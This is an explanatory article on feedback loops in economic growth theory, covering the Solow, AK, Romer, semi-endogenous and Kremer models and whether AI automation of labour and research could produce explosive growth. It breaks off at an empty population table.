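# Technological and Economic Feedback Loops in Growth Theory and Models of Explosive Growth

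## What does it mean for growth to feed on itself?

Economic growth is the rise, over years and decades, in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually state it as the annual percentage change in gross domestic product (GDP), or in gross world product for the whole planet. In *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, Jones (2019) puts the growth of US GDP per person at about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Because growth compounds, income per person at that rate doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold in 150 years.

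Growth theory is the branch of economics that tries to explain where such a rate comes from and what could change it, and much of the explanation involves feedback. Growth feeds on itself when the thing that grows helps produce more of itself, as when a steelworks supplies the girders for the next steelworks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such loops. In the technological feedback loop, progress in one research field raises productivity in other fields, whose progress in turn raises productivity in the first. For example, better computers help chemists find better materials, which engineers use to build better computers. In the economic feedback loop, higher output funds more capital or more research, which raises output again.

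### Production functions and diminishing returns

To measure the strength of a loop, economists need a rule that connects inputs to output. They call such a rule a production function, and the one they use most is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents are elasticities, so if capital rises by 1% and nothing else changes, output rises by about α%. In a competitive market, where each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, the exponent also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of that input. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models with AI, puts capital's share in the developed world at roughly a third over the long run.

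Suppose α is 0.4, and an economy with 100 machines produces 100 units of output. Adding 100 machines, with the same workers and technology, raises output to about 132. Another 100 raise it to about 155. The second batch costs as much as the first but adds 23 units instead of 32. Economists call this diminishing returns. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that as machines multiply around a fixed workforce, all the workers are eventually busy with the machines they already run. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, because their exponents, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1.

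An economy can easily double its machines by setting aside part of its output to build them. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) observe that capital accumulates with output whereas labour does not, and they trace much of the character of modern growth to that asymmetry. An input that grows because people invest output in it is called an accumulable factor. The economic loop has to pass through such factors, so diminishing returns to them weaken it each time output is reinvested.

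### Rival objects and non-rival ideas

Technology, the A in the formula, differs from machines and workers because it is non-rival. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, defined a good as rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and as non-rival if one person's use does not limit anyone else's. A lathe is rival. So is a skill such as the ability to add, because it is tied to a person who can be in only one place at a time. The design of a new product is non-rival because, once it exists, any number of factories can use it at the same time.

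Romer's example is a maker of computer disk drives. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double production, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it doesn't have to pay for the design again. Suppose it had also doubled the design effort to 20,000 hours and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Two factories would then produce three times the original storage capacity. Since doubling the rival inputs (here, factories and workers) is enough to double output, doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

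The same property explains why ideas can raise living standards more easily than equipment alone can. In Jones's example, an extra computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet can make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Increasing returns make accelerating growth possible, but they do not determine how hard it is to add to the stock of ideas.

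### Good's argument and the equation that tests it

A famous argument by the mathematician I. J. Good does not address that difficulty. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

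Good's premises establish a loop, but a loop alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. For example, the first machine might design a successor 10% better than itself, the successor might manage only a 5% improvement because the easy gains are gone, and each later improvement might be half the size of the one before. Every machine would then build a better one, as Good supposed, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Whether self-improvement explodes or fizzles out depends on how much each gain helps with the next one, relative to how much harder the next one has become.

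One equation captures that contest. Let y be the quantity that feeds on itself, measured so that it starts at 1, and let it change according to

dy/dt = g · y^(1−β)

In the equation dy/dt = g · y^(1−β), the left side is the amount by which y rises per year, and g is the initial growth rate, with y starting at 1. The exponent 1−β is the strength of the feedback: when y rises by 1%, the yearly addition to y rises by (1−β)%. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g · y^(−β). If β is above 0, the growth rate falls as y rises. If β is 0, the growth rate is constant, which is exponential growth. If β is below 0, the growth rate rises with y, and y reaches infinity at a finite date.

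When β is not 0, the solution is y = (1 + βgt)^(1/β), where t is the number of years elapsed. Starting from y = 1 and growth of 2% a year, it gives these paths:

| β | y after 50 years | Growth rate in year 50 | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.3% | 41 years | 59 years |
| 0 | 2.72 | 2% | 35 years | 35 years |
| −0.5 | 4 | 4% | 29 years | 21 years |

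After 50 years the three economies are still comparable in size. By year 99 the slowing economy has nearly quadrupled, the exponential one is about seven times its original size, and the accelerating one is 10,000 times its original size, one year before the equation gives an infinite value.

Each doubling of y takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β at −0.5, that factor is about 0.71, so the doublings take 29.3 years, 20.7 years, 14.6 years and so on. These durations form a geometric series that adds up to exactly 100 years, so y doubles infinitely many times, and reaches infinity, in that time. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so y grows without limit but does not reach infinity in finite time.

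The same test works on quantities of inputs and outputs, without calculus. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, uses an example that starts with 200 units of input yielding 20 units of output. The system reinvests a tenth of the output, or 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1%. Later the inputs have doubled to 400. If output has also doubled, to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and growth is still 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, it reinvests 8 units and growth is 2%. A loop operates in both cases, but growth speeds up only if output more than doubles when inputs double.

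On its own, the feedback loop produces constant exponential growth only if β = 0, with growth slowing at higher values and accelerating at lower ones. The long run of 2% growth in the United States is therefore somewhat puzzling. Either β happens to be almost exactly 0, or it is above 0 and some force outside the loop, such as a growing number of researchers, has kept growth from slowing.

### What "explosive" means

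Writers on fast growth use "explosive" in at least three ways. The loosest sense covers any growth whose rate keeps rising. The precise term for that is "superexponential", and Davidson and colleagues treat the two words as equivalent.

Others define explosive growth by its rate. In the 2021 report, Davidson counts growth as explosive when gross world product rises by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a catastrophe does not qualify. The 30% threshold is not entirely arbitrary, since it is about ten times the recent growth rate of the world economy. Ten years of growth at 30% would multiply output almost fourteenfold, which would take more than 130 years at 2%.

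In the strictest usage, growth is explosive only if it leads to a mathematical singularity, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. This is also called hyperbolic growth, after the shape of its curve. Trammell and Korinek call it a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises forever but output stays finite at every date.

An economy can fit one of these usages but not another. One that grew at a steady 35% would exceed the 30% threshold without accelerating. In the accelerating example above, the growth rate always equals 2 divided by the number of years remaining until year 100, so it stays below 30% until year 93, even though the equation has a singularity at year 100.

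Growth can also accelerate indefinitely without reaching a singularity. The one-variable equation hides this because its feedback is a power of y, and with powers every accelerating path reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that other forms of feedback behave differently. If the yearly increase in y is proportional to y times its own logarithm, y grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. The same is true of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. From three months of such figures, an observer could infer that growth was superexponential, but not whether it would reach a singularity.

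Hardly anyone who works with these models expects output to become infinite. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules it out, as it rules out exponential growth that lasts forever. They do take seriously an economy that follows such a path for a while, until land, energy or some other limit begins to bind. Ord treats a singularity in the equations as physicists do, as a sign of where the model must break down. On this reading, something the model leaves out has to take over before the date at which output would become infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that even well before that date, any forecast of explosive growth takes economic models outside the range in which anyone has tested them. They therefore advise against high confidence in their own estimate, which is about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

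The feedback equation lets every gain start producing further gains at once, but a new machine takes time to design and build. Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 supposed that computers had taken over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of year four. This is the feedback equation with β = −1. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, however fast the researchers work. The first five doublings happen as before, over a little under four years, and each later doubling takes a month. Speed then grows about 4,000-fold a year, but this growth is exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord proves that a loop that takes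 at least some minimum time to complete can never produce a singularity, however much it adds on each trip.

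## Can capital accumulation sustain growth by itself?

In the simplest economic feedback loop, people save part of what the economy produces and invest it in machines, which then produce more. This loop includes no research. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, Solow (1956) worked out where it leads, and growth theorists still start from his model.

### Why the loop stops in the Solow model

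Suppose that technology and the workforce both stay fixed, and choose units in which each equals 1. The Cobb-Douglas formula then shrinks to Y = K^α. Each year people invest a fixed share s of output in new machines, while wear and tear destroys a fixed share δ of the existing ones, so capital changes according to

dK/dt = s · K^α − δ · K

Solow's original version measures output net of depreciation and lets the workforce grow at rate n. Capital per worker then follows the same equation with n in place of δ, because workforce growth reduces capital per worker much as depreciation does.

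Take α = 0.4, a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, and start with one unit of capital:

| Capital | Output | Investment | Depreciation | Growth rate of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.0% |
| 10.1 | 2.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

Between the top and bottom rows, depreciation rises tenfold because there are ten times as many machines to wear out, but output and investment rise only two and a half times. Once capital reaches about 10, all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. Economists call this a steady state. Setting investment equal to depreciation gives the steady-state level of capital, K = (s/δ)^(1/(1−α)).

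If people start saving 40% of output instead of 20%, investment jumps to twice depreciation, so capital initially grows at 5% a year and output at 2%, but growth then slows. After 50 years output has reached 3.7 and is growing by only a quarter of a percent a year, and it eventually settles at 4, with capital at 32. People end up better off, since they consume 60% of 4 units instead of 80% of 2.5, but long-run growth is still zero.

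The loop gain is the percentage growth that returns after one trip around a loop when an accumulable factor grows by 1%. In this model it equals α. With α = 0.4, an extra 1% of capital raises output, and therefore investment, by 0.4%, which in time supports only 0.4% more capital. Such a loop can amplify growth that comes from somewhere else. If technology improves once by 1%, output rises by 1%, then by a further 0.4% as capital catches up, then by 0.16%, and so on to a total of about 1.67%, or 1/(1−α). Technology that improves by 1.2% every year therefore produces growth of 2% a year. Without an outside source of growth, each trip around the loop returns less than the one before, and growth dies out.

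The capital accumulation loop breaks because investment doesn't increase the workforce. The loop gain would be 1 if the workforce doubled whenever the machines did, but, as Solow put it in a footnote, "capital cannot be used to produce labor".

### The AK model

If α equals 1, output is simply proportional to capital, Y = A · K, which gives the AK model its name. The growth rate is then

growth = s · A − δ

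If each unit of capital produces 0.35 units of output a year, an economy with 20% saving and 5% depreciation grows at 2% a year forever. Doubling the saving rate permanently raises growth to 9% a year, whereas in the Solow model it causes only a one-time rise in the level of output.

It is hard to explain how capital accumulation alone could sustain growth in an economy that needs workers. Before Solow, Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar derived the same growth formula from a model in which each machine needs a fixed number of workers. Aghion and Howitt (2008) point out in *The AK Model* that the formula holds in the Harrod-Domar model only while workers are idle for lack of machines. If capital per person keeps rising, the economy eventually runs out of workers to operate the machines, and output per person stops growing.

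Marvin Frankel found a way around this in a 1962 paper that attracted little notice until 2000, as Dimaria recounts in *Cannon Was Right But Incomplete*. In Frankel's model each firm faces the usual diminishing returns to its own machines, with an exponent of, say, 0.4. But firms also learn by installing machines, and other firms can use what they learn. Technology therefore rises with the whole economy's capital stock, raised to some power. If that power is 0.6, the two exponents add up to 1, so learning exactly offsets diminishing returns and growth is steady, as in the AK model. With weaker learning, growth fades as in the Solow model, and with stronger learning it accelerates without limit.

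Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, made knowledge the main form of capital. Firms invest in it deliberately, but they can't keep it entirely secret, so each firm's investment also makes other firms more productive. Output per person can then grow without bound even if the population stays constant. In Romer's general model the growth rate may rise over time, but diminishing returns in research put a ceiling on it. Later writers extracted the version with constant growth, which is a special case.

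Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, showed that growth can continue forever without knowledge spillovers or increasing returns if the economy has a "core" of capital goods that it can make entirely from other capital goods, with no direct or indirect input from anything in fixed supply. Skills count as capital in this model, since people can invest in them. Consumer goods may still depend on land or another fixed factor, in which case consumption grows more slowly than capital but never stops growing. For example, if capital grows at 5% a year and has an exponent of 0.4 in making consumer goods, consumption grows at 2%. Unlike in the Solow model, a tax on investment lowers growth permanently. A tax on consumption lowers only the level of consumption.

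### Machines that do every production task

Automation also leads to Y = A · K, but by making workers unnecessary, whereas Frankel and Romer kept the workers and added something that grows alongside capital. Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) supplied the model, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) reduces it to its simplest form. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of many tasks, whose weights add up to 1. People do each task until it is automated, after which capital does it. The exponent on capital is therefore the combined weight of the automated tasks. If that weight is 0.4, the result is the Solow model above. If every task is automated, labour drops out of the formula and Y = A · K.

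In a model that Trammell and Korinek analyse, investors can spend capital on ordinary equipment or on robots that substitute perfectly for workers. At first nobody builds robots, because human labour is cheap compared with robots. As equipment accumulates, wages rise, and beyond a certain ratio of capital to workers robots become the better investment. Investment can therefore shift to robots without any technical breakthrough, provided that someone could build them at some price.

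To continue the earlier example, suppose that robots able to do as much work as the entire human workforce cost one unit of output. Once robots do nearly all the work, output is highest with 60% of capital in robots and 40% in equipment, matching the exponents. Output is then (0.4K)^0.4 · (0.6K)^0.6, or about 0.51 · K. Doubling capital doubles both the equipment and the robot workforce, so returns to capital do not diminish. With 20% saving and 5% depreciation, the economy that had stopped growing now grows at about 5% a year. If the same robots cost a tenth as much, it grows at about 36%.

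Full automation doesn't guarantee endless growth, however. If those robots cost more than about 3.3 units, saving would not cover wear and tear in an economy that ran on machines alone, and output would again settle at a fixed level. Solow's paper already included an example of this kind, in which machines can produce some output without workers, so the return on an extra machine never falls below a certain floor. If that floor is high enough, given the saving rate and the growth of the workforce, capital and output per worker increase forever.

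Erdil and Besiroglu put dollar figures on the condition. In their model, people invest output in both AI workers and ordinary capital, technology is constant, and labour has an exponent of 0.7. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker as productive as the average US worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the saving rate. Their rough estimate of that cost is $15,000, found by dividing the computation a human brain performs in a year by the computation a dollar buys. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is about what Western countries have historically saved. At $50,000, the required saving rate would be 46%. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers only computing and electricity, so jobs that need a body would cost more to automate. Spreading investment over a few years to account for construction delays lowers the predicted growth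 rate only slightly.

### Fast growth, and when it accelerates

Even growth of 36% a year is not an explosion in the strict sense if the rate is constant. Trammell and Korinek interpret A in the AK formula as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If technology does not improve, A stays constant, so a large stock of machines grows at the same percentage rate as a small one. This corresponds to β = 0 in the feedback equation.

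Once technology improves, each machine builds more machines than its predecessors did, so the growth rate rises. Suppose A starts at 0.51 and improves by 2% a year. Capital initially grows at about 5% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and capital grows at 15%, and after 70 years it grows at 36%. Output stays finite at every date, because A does, so this is a Type I explosion. Steady technological progress is enough to produce it, whereas the same progress yields steady growth in the Solow model. Research funded from output can make the acceleration stronger, as a later section explains.

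A fixed supply of land or minerals would restore the Solow result, at least formally. If natural resources have an exponent of 0.05, which Trammell and Korinek treat as an upper estimate of their share of income, full automation raises the exponent on capital to 0.95 instead of 1. With fixed technology, growth must eventually stop, though in the example that began at 5% growth, capital would first multiply more than a million times. With improving technology, growth is exponential instead of accelerating, but its rate is 20 times the rate of technological progress, because 1/(1−0.95) is 20. Growth would slow much sooner if machines were a poor substitute for resources, so that resources' share of income rose as they became scarce.

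### The evidence against an exponent near 1

Workers still receive most of the income. Capital's share, which equals its exponent in a competitive market, has stayed near a third in the United States for most of the past century. If machines were close to doing every task, labour's share would be heading towards zero. Trammell and Korinek find no sign of that in data up to 2025: growth has not risen, any increase in capital's share is modest, and capital and labour still complement each other. The steadiness of the shares also counts against Zeira's model as a description of the past, because the model implies that automation since the Industrial Revolution should have raised both capital's share and the growth rate.

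Defenders of the AK model replied that income shares understate capital's contribution to output. If firms learn from one another's investment, capital adds more to output than its owners earn, so the true exponent could be well above a third. According to Aghion and Howitt, Romer estimated it in 1987 at between 0.7 and 1. They describe the debate that followed as closed, largely because of evidence on convergence. In an AK economy, two regions with the same saving rate grow equally fast, however much capital each has, so the poorer one never catches up. But US states that were poorer in 1880 grew faster over the next 120 years. Countries do converge more slowly than a capital exponent of one-third would imply, but Mankiw, Romer and Weil explained this in 1992 by counting education as a second kind of capital. They put the exponents on physical and human capital at about a third each, so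 even their sum is less than 1.

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) tested the AK model's most distinctive implication, that a lasting rise in investment permanently raises growth. Investment rates rose in many rich countries after 1950, while growth rates stayed flat or fell. Jones estimated that a permanent increase in the investment rate raises growth for only eight to ten years. The US record is especially hard to reconcile with a capital loop that speeds up as technology improves. GDP per person grew by 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75% from 1929 to 1987. Growth rates vary so much from year to year that the data can't exclude a sizeable change in the average, but extending the 1880–1929 trend to 1987 gives a level of GDP per person only about 5% off the actual one.

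*A Defense of AK Growth Models* disputes this. It uses data going back to the 19th century, and data from many countries after the Second World War, and finds that investment and growth move together over long periods. But this correlation does not show whether high investment causes fast growth or fast growth attracts investment. Romer had relied on a similar correlation in the 1980s, but examined it more closely in *Capital, Labor, and Productivity* (1990). If investment improved technology enough to cancel diminishing returns, an extra machine would add as much to output in a country that invests heavily as in one that does not. Romer found that it tends to add less. The estimates were too imprecise to show that investment has no effect on technology, but they led Romer to abandon the earlier claim and conclude that long-run productivity growth must depend on something that does not rise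 in step with investment.

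## How does research sustain growth when ideas get harder to find?

If accumulating machines can't sustain growth by itself, technology has to keep improving, and it improves mostly through research. Growth theorists model the rate of improvement with a second production function, whose output is ideas.

### The law of idea production

For a single research field, the function is

new ideas per year = R^λ · A^(1−β)

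Here A is the field's stock of ideas, which also measures its level of technology, and R is research effort, usually the number of researchers. The equation omits a constant multiplier that sets the units.

The exponent λ, the parallelization penalty, measures how much a field's yearly discoveries increase when more people work on it at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find. If λ is 0.5, doubling it produces only 41% more ideas, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

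The exponent β measures diminishing returns to ideas. Past discoveries can help today's researchers, who build on them, but they can also leave only the harder problems unsolved. Dividing the law by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose that technology doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. If β is 0, the researchers find twice as many ideas a year, and technology grows at the same percentage rate as before. If β is 0.5, they find 41% more ideas, but the growth rate falls by 29%. If β is 1, they find as many ideas as before, and the growth rate halves. If β is 3, they find a quarter as many, and the growth rate falls to an eighth. When economists write that ideas are getting harder to find, they usually mean that β is above 0, so that a given percentage improvement takes more and more research, though researchers may still be finding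 more ideas each year than their predecessors did.

### Romer's model: constant research, constant growth

In the 1990 paper that defined non-rival goods, Romer set λ to 1 and β to 0. Firms in the model pay researchers to design new kinds of machines. A firm that patents a design can charge more for the machine than it costs to make, and the profit repays the cost of the research. Competitors can't make the patented machine, but they can study its design. In Romer's example, the inventor of a "wodget" can learn from the patent on a widget without paying anyone. Each design therefore adds to the knowledge available to every researcher. An engineer today is more productive than one with the same schooling a century ago because she can use the solutions found since then.

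Since β is 0, the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers, and a constant number produces constant growth forever. A government that permanently moves more people into research therefore raises the growth rate permanently. Romer concluded that markets would leave too few people in research, partly because inventors earn nothing from what other researchers learn from their designs.

Romer acknowledged that this result depended heavily on setting β to 0, and wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If researchers' productivity did not keep up with the stock of ideas, people would gradually leave research for manufacturing and growth would slow. Romer considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were running out, and saw no sign of it in recent history.

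### Jones's objection

When β is 0, the growth rate rises with the number of researchers, which economists call a scale effect. This effect does not make growth accelerate in Romer's own model, because he held the population and its skills constant to simplify the mathematics. But if the research workforce keeps expanding, the growth rate should keep rising too.

Jones (1995) made this objection in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Ha and Howitt (2006) report in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* that the number of US scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) has risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s. In Romer's model, a fivefold rise would have turned 2% growth into 10%. Even with λ = 0.5, growth would have reached about 4.5%. Actual growth did not rise. In the companion paper that tested the AK model, Jones acknowledged that some other lasting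 change might have offset the effect of the extra researchers, but the offset would have had to be almost exact.

### Semi-endogenous growth

Jones kept the law of idea production but let β be greater than 0. The long-run growth rate then follows in a few steps:

1. On a balanced growth path, technology grows at a constant rate, so R^λ · A^(−β) must stay constant.
2. If research effort grows at rate g_R, then R^λ grows at rate λ · g_R.
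3. If technology grows at rate g_A, then A^(−β) shrinks at rate β · g_A.
4. The product stays constant only if the two rates are equal, so λ · g_R = β · g_A.
5. Therefore g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times technology doubles in the long run when research effort doubles. If research effort grows at a steady rate g_R, the growth rate of technology tends towards r · g_R. When technology grows faster than that, ideas get harder to find faster than rising research effort can make up for, so growth slows. When technology grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up.

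Suppose r is 0.32 and research effort grows by 4% a year. Technology then grows by 0.32 × 4%, or about 1.3% a year. With a capital exponent of 0.4, capital accumulation amplifies this to about 2.1% annual growth in output per worker, close to the historical US rate. Each doubling of technology takes a little over three doublings of research effort, so annual research must rise almost ninefold to maintain the same rate of progress.

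The table compares annual growth rates of technology under Romer's assumption and Jones's. Both cases use λ = 1, and Jones's uses β = 3.1, which gives r = 0.32.

| β | Research effort | At the start | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0 | grows 4% a year | 1.3% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 3.1 | constant | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
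| 3.1 | grows 4% a year | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3.1 | doubles at once, then grows 4% a year | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When β is 3.1 and effort stops growing, technology keeps improving, but at a slowing rate. After a century it has risen by 67%, whereas with continued growth in effort it would have reached about 3.6 times its starting level. In the last row, a country suddenly doubles its research. Growth doubles at first, then drifts back to its old rate, and technology ends up about 25% higher than it would have been. In this model, a research subsidy changes the long-run level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

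Research effort can't grow faster than the population forever, because the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%. In the long run, technology therefore grows at r times the rate of population growth. Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

A temporary boost can still last a long time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) considers an economy whose technology grows at 2%, above its balanced rate of 1%. If β is 3, roughly the estimate for the whole US economy, growth falls halfway back to 1% in 14 years. If β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, the same fall takes 203 years.

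Jones believes that temporary boosts have raised US growth since 1950. He attributes about 0.5 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in income per person to longer schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, and 0.3 to better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. Another 0.7 points come from a rising share of people in research, and only 0.3 from population growth. The split between the last two is rough, because it assumes that 1% more research effort eventually yields a third of a percent more technology. Schooling, employment and the research share can't rise forever. If they level off and the workforce keeps growing at 1% a year, income per person will eventually grow by only about a third of a percent a year.

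Semi-endogenous economies can also go through cycles instead of settling down smoothly. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, by Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), lets knowledge go out of date. If past discoveries make new ones hard enough to find, the stock of knowledge can rise so far that new ideas no longer replace obsolete ones. The stock then falls, discovery becomes easier, and the cycle starts again. Le Van and colleagues chose extreme parameter values to show that such cycles are possible, and do not present the values as estimates for any real economy.

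### New product lines

Many economists disliked the conclusion that policy can't affect long-run growth. Several of them, including Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt, sought another explanation for why more researchers had not brought faster growth. Like semi-endogenous models, their models belong to the second generation of endogenous growth theory, but they keep β at 0 within each product line.

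In these models, a larger economy makes more kinds of products, and each kind needs its own research. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, gives the example of contraceptives. A wider choice makes the average consumer better off, but improving every type takes more research than improving one. Suppose an economy has a million researchers and 10,000 product lines, or 100 researchers per line. If the population doubles, the numbers of researchers and product lines also double, so each line still has 100 researchers. Products therefore improve at the same rate, although the economy does twice as much research.

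Growth depends on the share of people who do research, because that share determines how many researchers work on each product line. Growth can continue without population growth, and a lasting increase in the research share raises the growth rate permanently. Population growth still contributes, because it increases the variety of products, which also makes people better off.

Jones (1998) points out in *Growth*, a short review of these models, that this explanation needs two exact coincidences. β must be 0 within each line, and the number of lines must rise exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of lines rises more slowly, each line gets more and more researchers, and growth accelerates as in Romer's model. If it rises faster, research per line falls until only population growth can sustain growth in income.

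However, a small gap between population growth and growth in the number of lines would take a long time to have a noticeable effect. If the population grows by 1% a year and the number of lines by 0.9%, research per line rises by only 0.1% a year, and technology growth rises from 1.3% to about 1.4% after a century. The semi-endogenous model also needs exponential growth, in its case of the population. Jones defends this by noting that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, whereas nothing comparable guarantees that ideas do.

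### Testing the two explanations

Economic growth has stayed steady while the research workforce has grown, which contradicts Romer's version but fits both families of models. To tell the two families apart, economists have to find out whether economic growth depends on the growth rate of research effort or on the share of resources that goes to research.

Ha and Howitt compared the two explanations using US data for 1950–2000. The growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds, both in the United States alone and across the five largest rich economies. Productivity growth showed no overall trend, but they argued that it should eventually have fallen too if semi-endogenous theory were right. US spending on R&D stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, which fits the product-line models. They also found a stable long-run relationship between R&D and GDP, but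 none between research effort and productivity. When they used each theory to forecast productivity growth beyond the data used to fit it, the semi-endogenous forecasts repeatedly showed a slowdown that did not happen.

They conceded that 50 years might be too short to reveal the long-run relationship, which is a serious possibility if growth can take decades to adjust. The result also depends on what counts as research. If the measure leaves out defence and space projects, which expanded fastest in the late 1950s and 1960s, the research share shows a clear upward trend, and the data no longer show the steady ratio that supports the product-line models. The data also end in 2000, and Jones notes that US productivity growth slowed from around 2003. Semi-endogenous models had predicted a slowdown, although other things could have caused it.

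Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies that tested the two explanations against each other. Much of their evidence favoured the product-line models (often called "Schumpeterian"), but Herzer found at least one weakness in every study. For example, some used patent counts to measure knowledge, and some interpolated missing R&D data. Herzer then ran new tests for 1980–2014 on the United States and on a panel of 19 other rich countries, using actual counts of researchers and measuring knowledge by productivity. Both sets of results favoured semi-endogenous growth.

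Since national data give such different answers, evidence from inside individual product lines is more informative. The product-line models need β to be 0 within each line, but Jones reports estimates above 0 almost everywhere economists have looked, from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. These estimates undermine the claim that growth could continue forever with a fixed number of researchers, although new product lines could still absorb part of the extra research.

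### Why one field cannot explode alone

A single field with β above 0 therefore can't explode, whether its research effort is fixed or grows at a steady rate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Jones's model to AI algorithms, measuring progress by the fall in computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. With research labour fixed, progress accelerates only if β is below 0. Past estimates for AI software do not meet that condition without a further feedback loop, such as AI systems doing part of the research.

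An explosion therefore requires progress in other fields or a feedback loop in which better technology increases research effort. If r is 0.32, this loop alone can speed up a field's growth only if each 1% improvement in the field's technology raises research effort by more than about 3.1%.

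## Did a feedback loop speed up growth in the past?

For most of history, better technology may have sped up growth by increasing the population, and with it research effort. A new crop or a better plough increased the harvest, which fed more people, who came up with more ideas. People were an accumulable factor because families turned extra output into more surviving children.

### Kremer's model

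Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the loop into equations. Output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · P^(1−θ)

The exponent on land is θ, and the amount of land is set to 1. Output per person is then A · P^(−θ), which falls as more people share the same land.

Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows when income per person is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore always returns to that level, and better technology ends up supporting more people instead of making people richer. For income per person, A · P^(−θ), to stay constant, population must grow 1/θ times as fast as technology. If θ is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

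The model also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists, technology improves faster in a larger population:

growth of A = g · P

Here g measures how inventive each person is. Multiplying by 1/θ gives

growth of P = (g/θ) · P

If the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. This is the feedback equation with β = −1, so the population would reach infinity at a finite date.

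This version leaves out diminishing returns to ideas. If they are included, as in Jones's model, the growth rate of technology is P^λ · A^(−β), and the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(λ−βθ). Growth accelerates only if λ exceeds βθ, or equivalently if the returns to research, r, exceed θ. If r is 0.32, a land exponent of a third is slightly too high for acceleration, because each 1% improvement in technology adds 3% more people and acceleration requires more than 3.1%. Kremer also considers a version with capital and a land exponent of 0.1. There, each 1% improvement adds 10% more people, well above the 3.1% required, so growth accelerates.

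Kremer's estimates imply a much higher r of 2, based on the assumption that technology grows by 2% a year while research effort grows only as fast as population, at 1%. Research effort has grown much faster than that in modern economies, so an r of 2 is probably too high for the present.

### Testing the model on a million years of population

Kremer compared the world's population with its growth rate over the following period, using 37 estimates that start in 1,000,000 BC. A straight line through the data explains 92% of the variation in growth rates. The line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and annual growth rises by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people.

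| Year | Population (millions) | Growth over the next period | Growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
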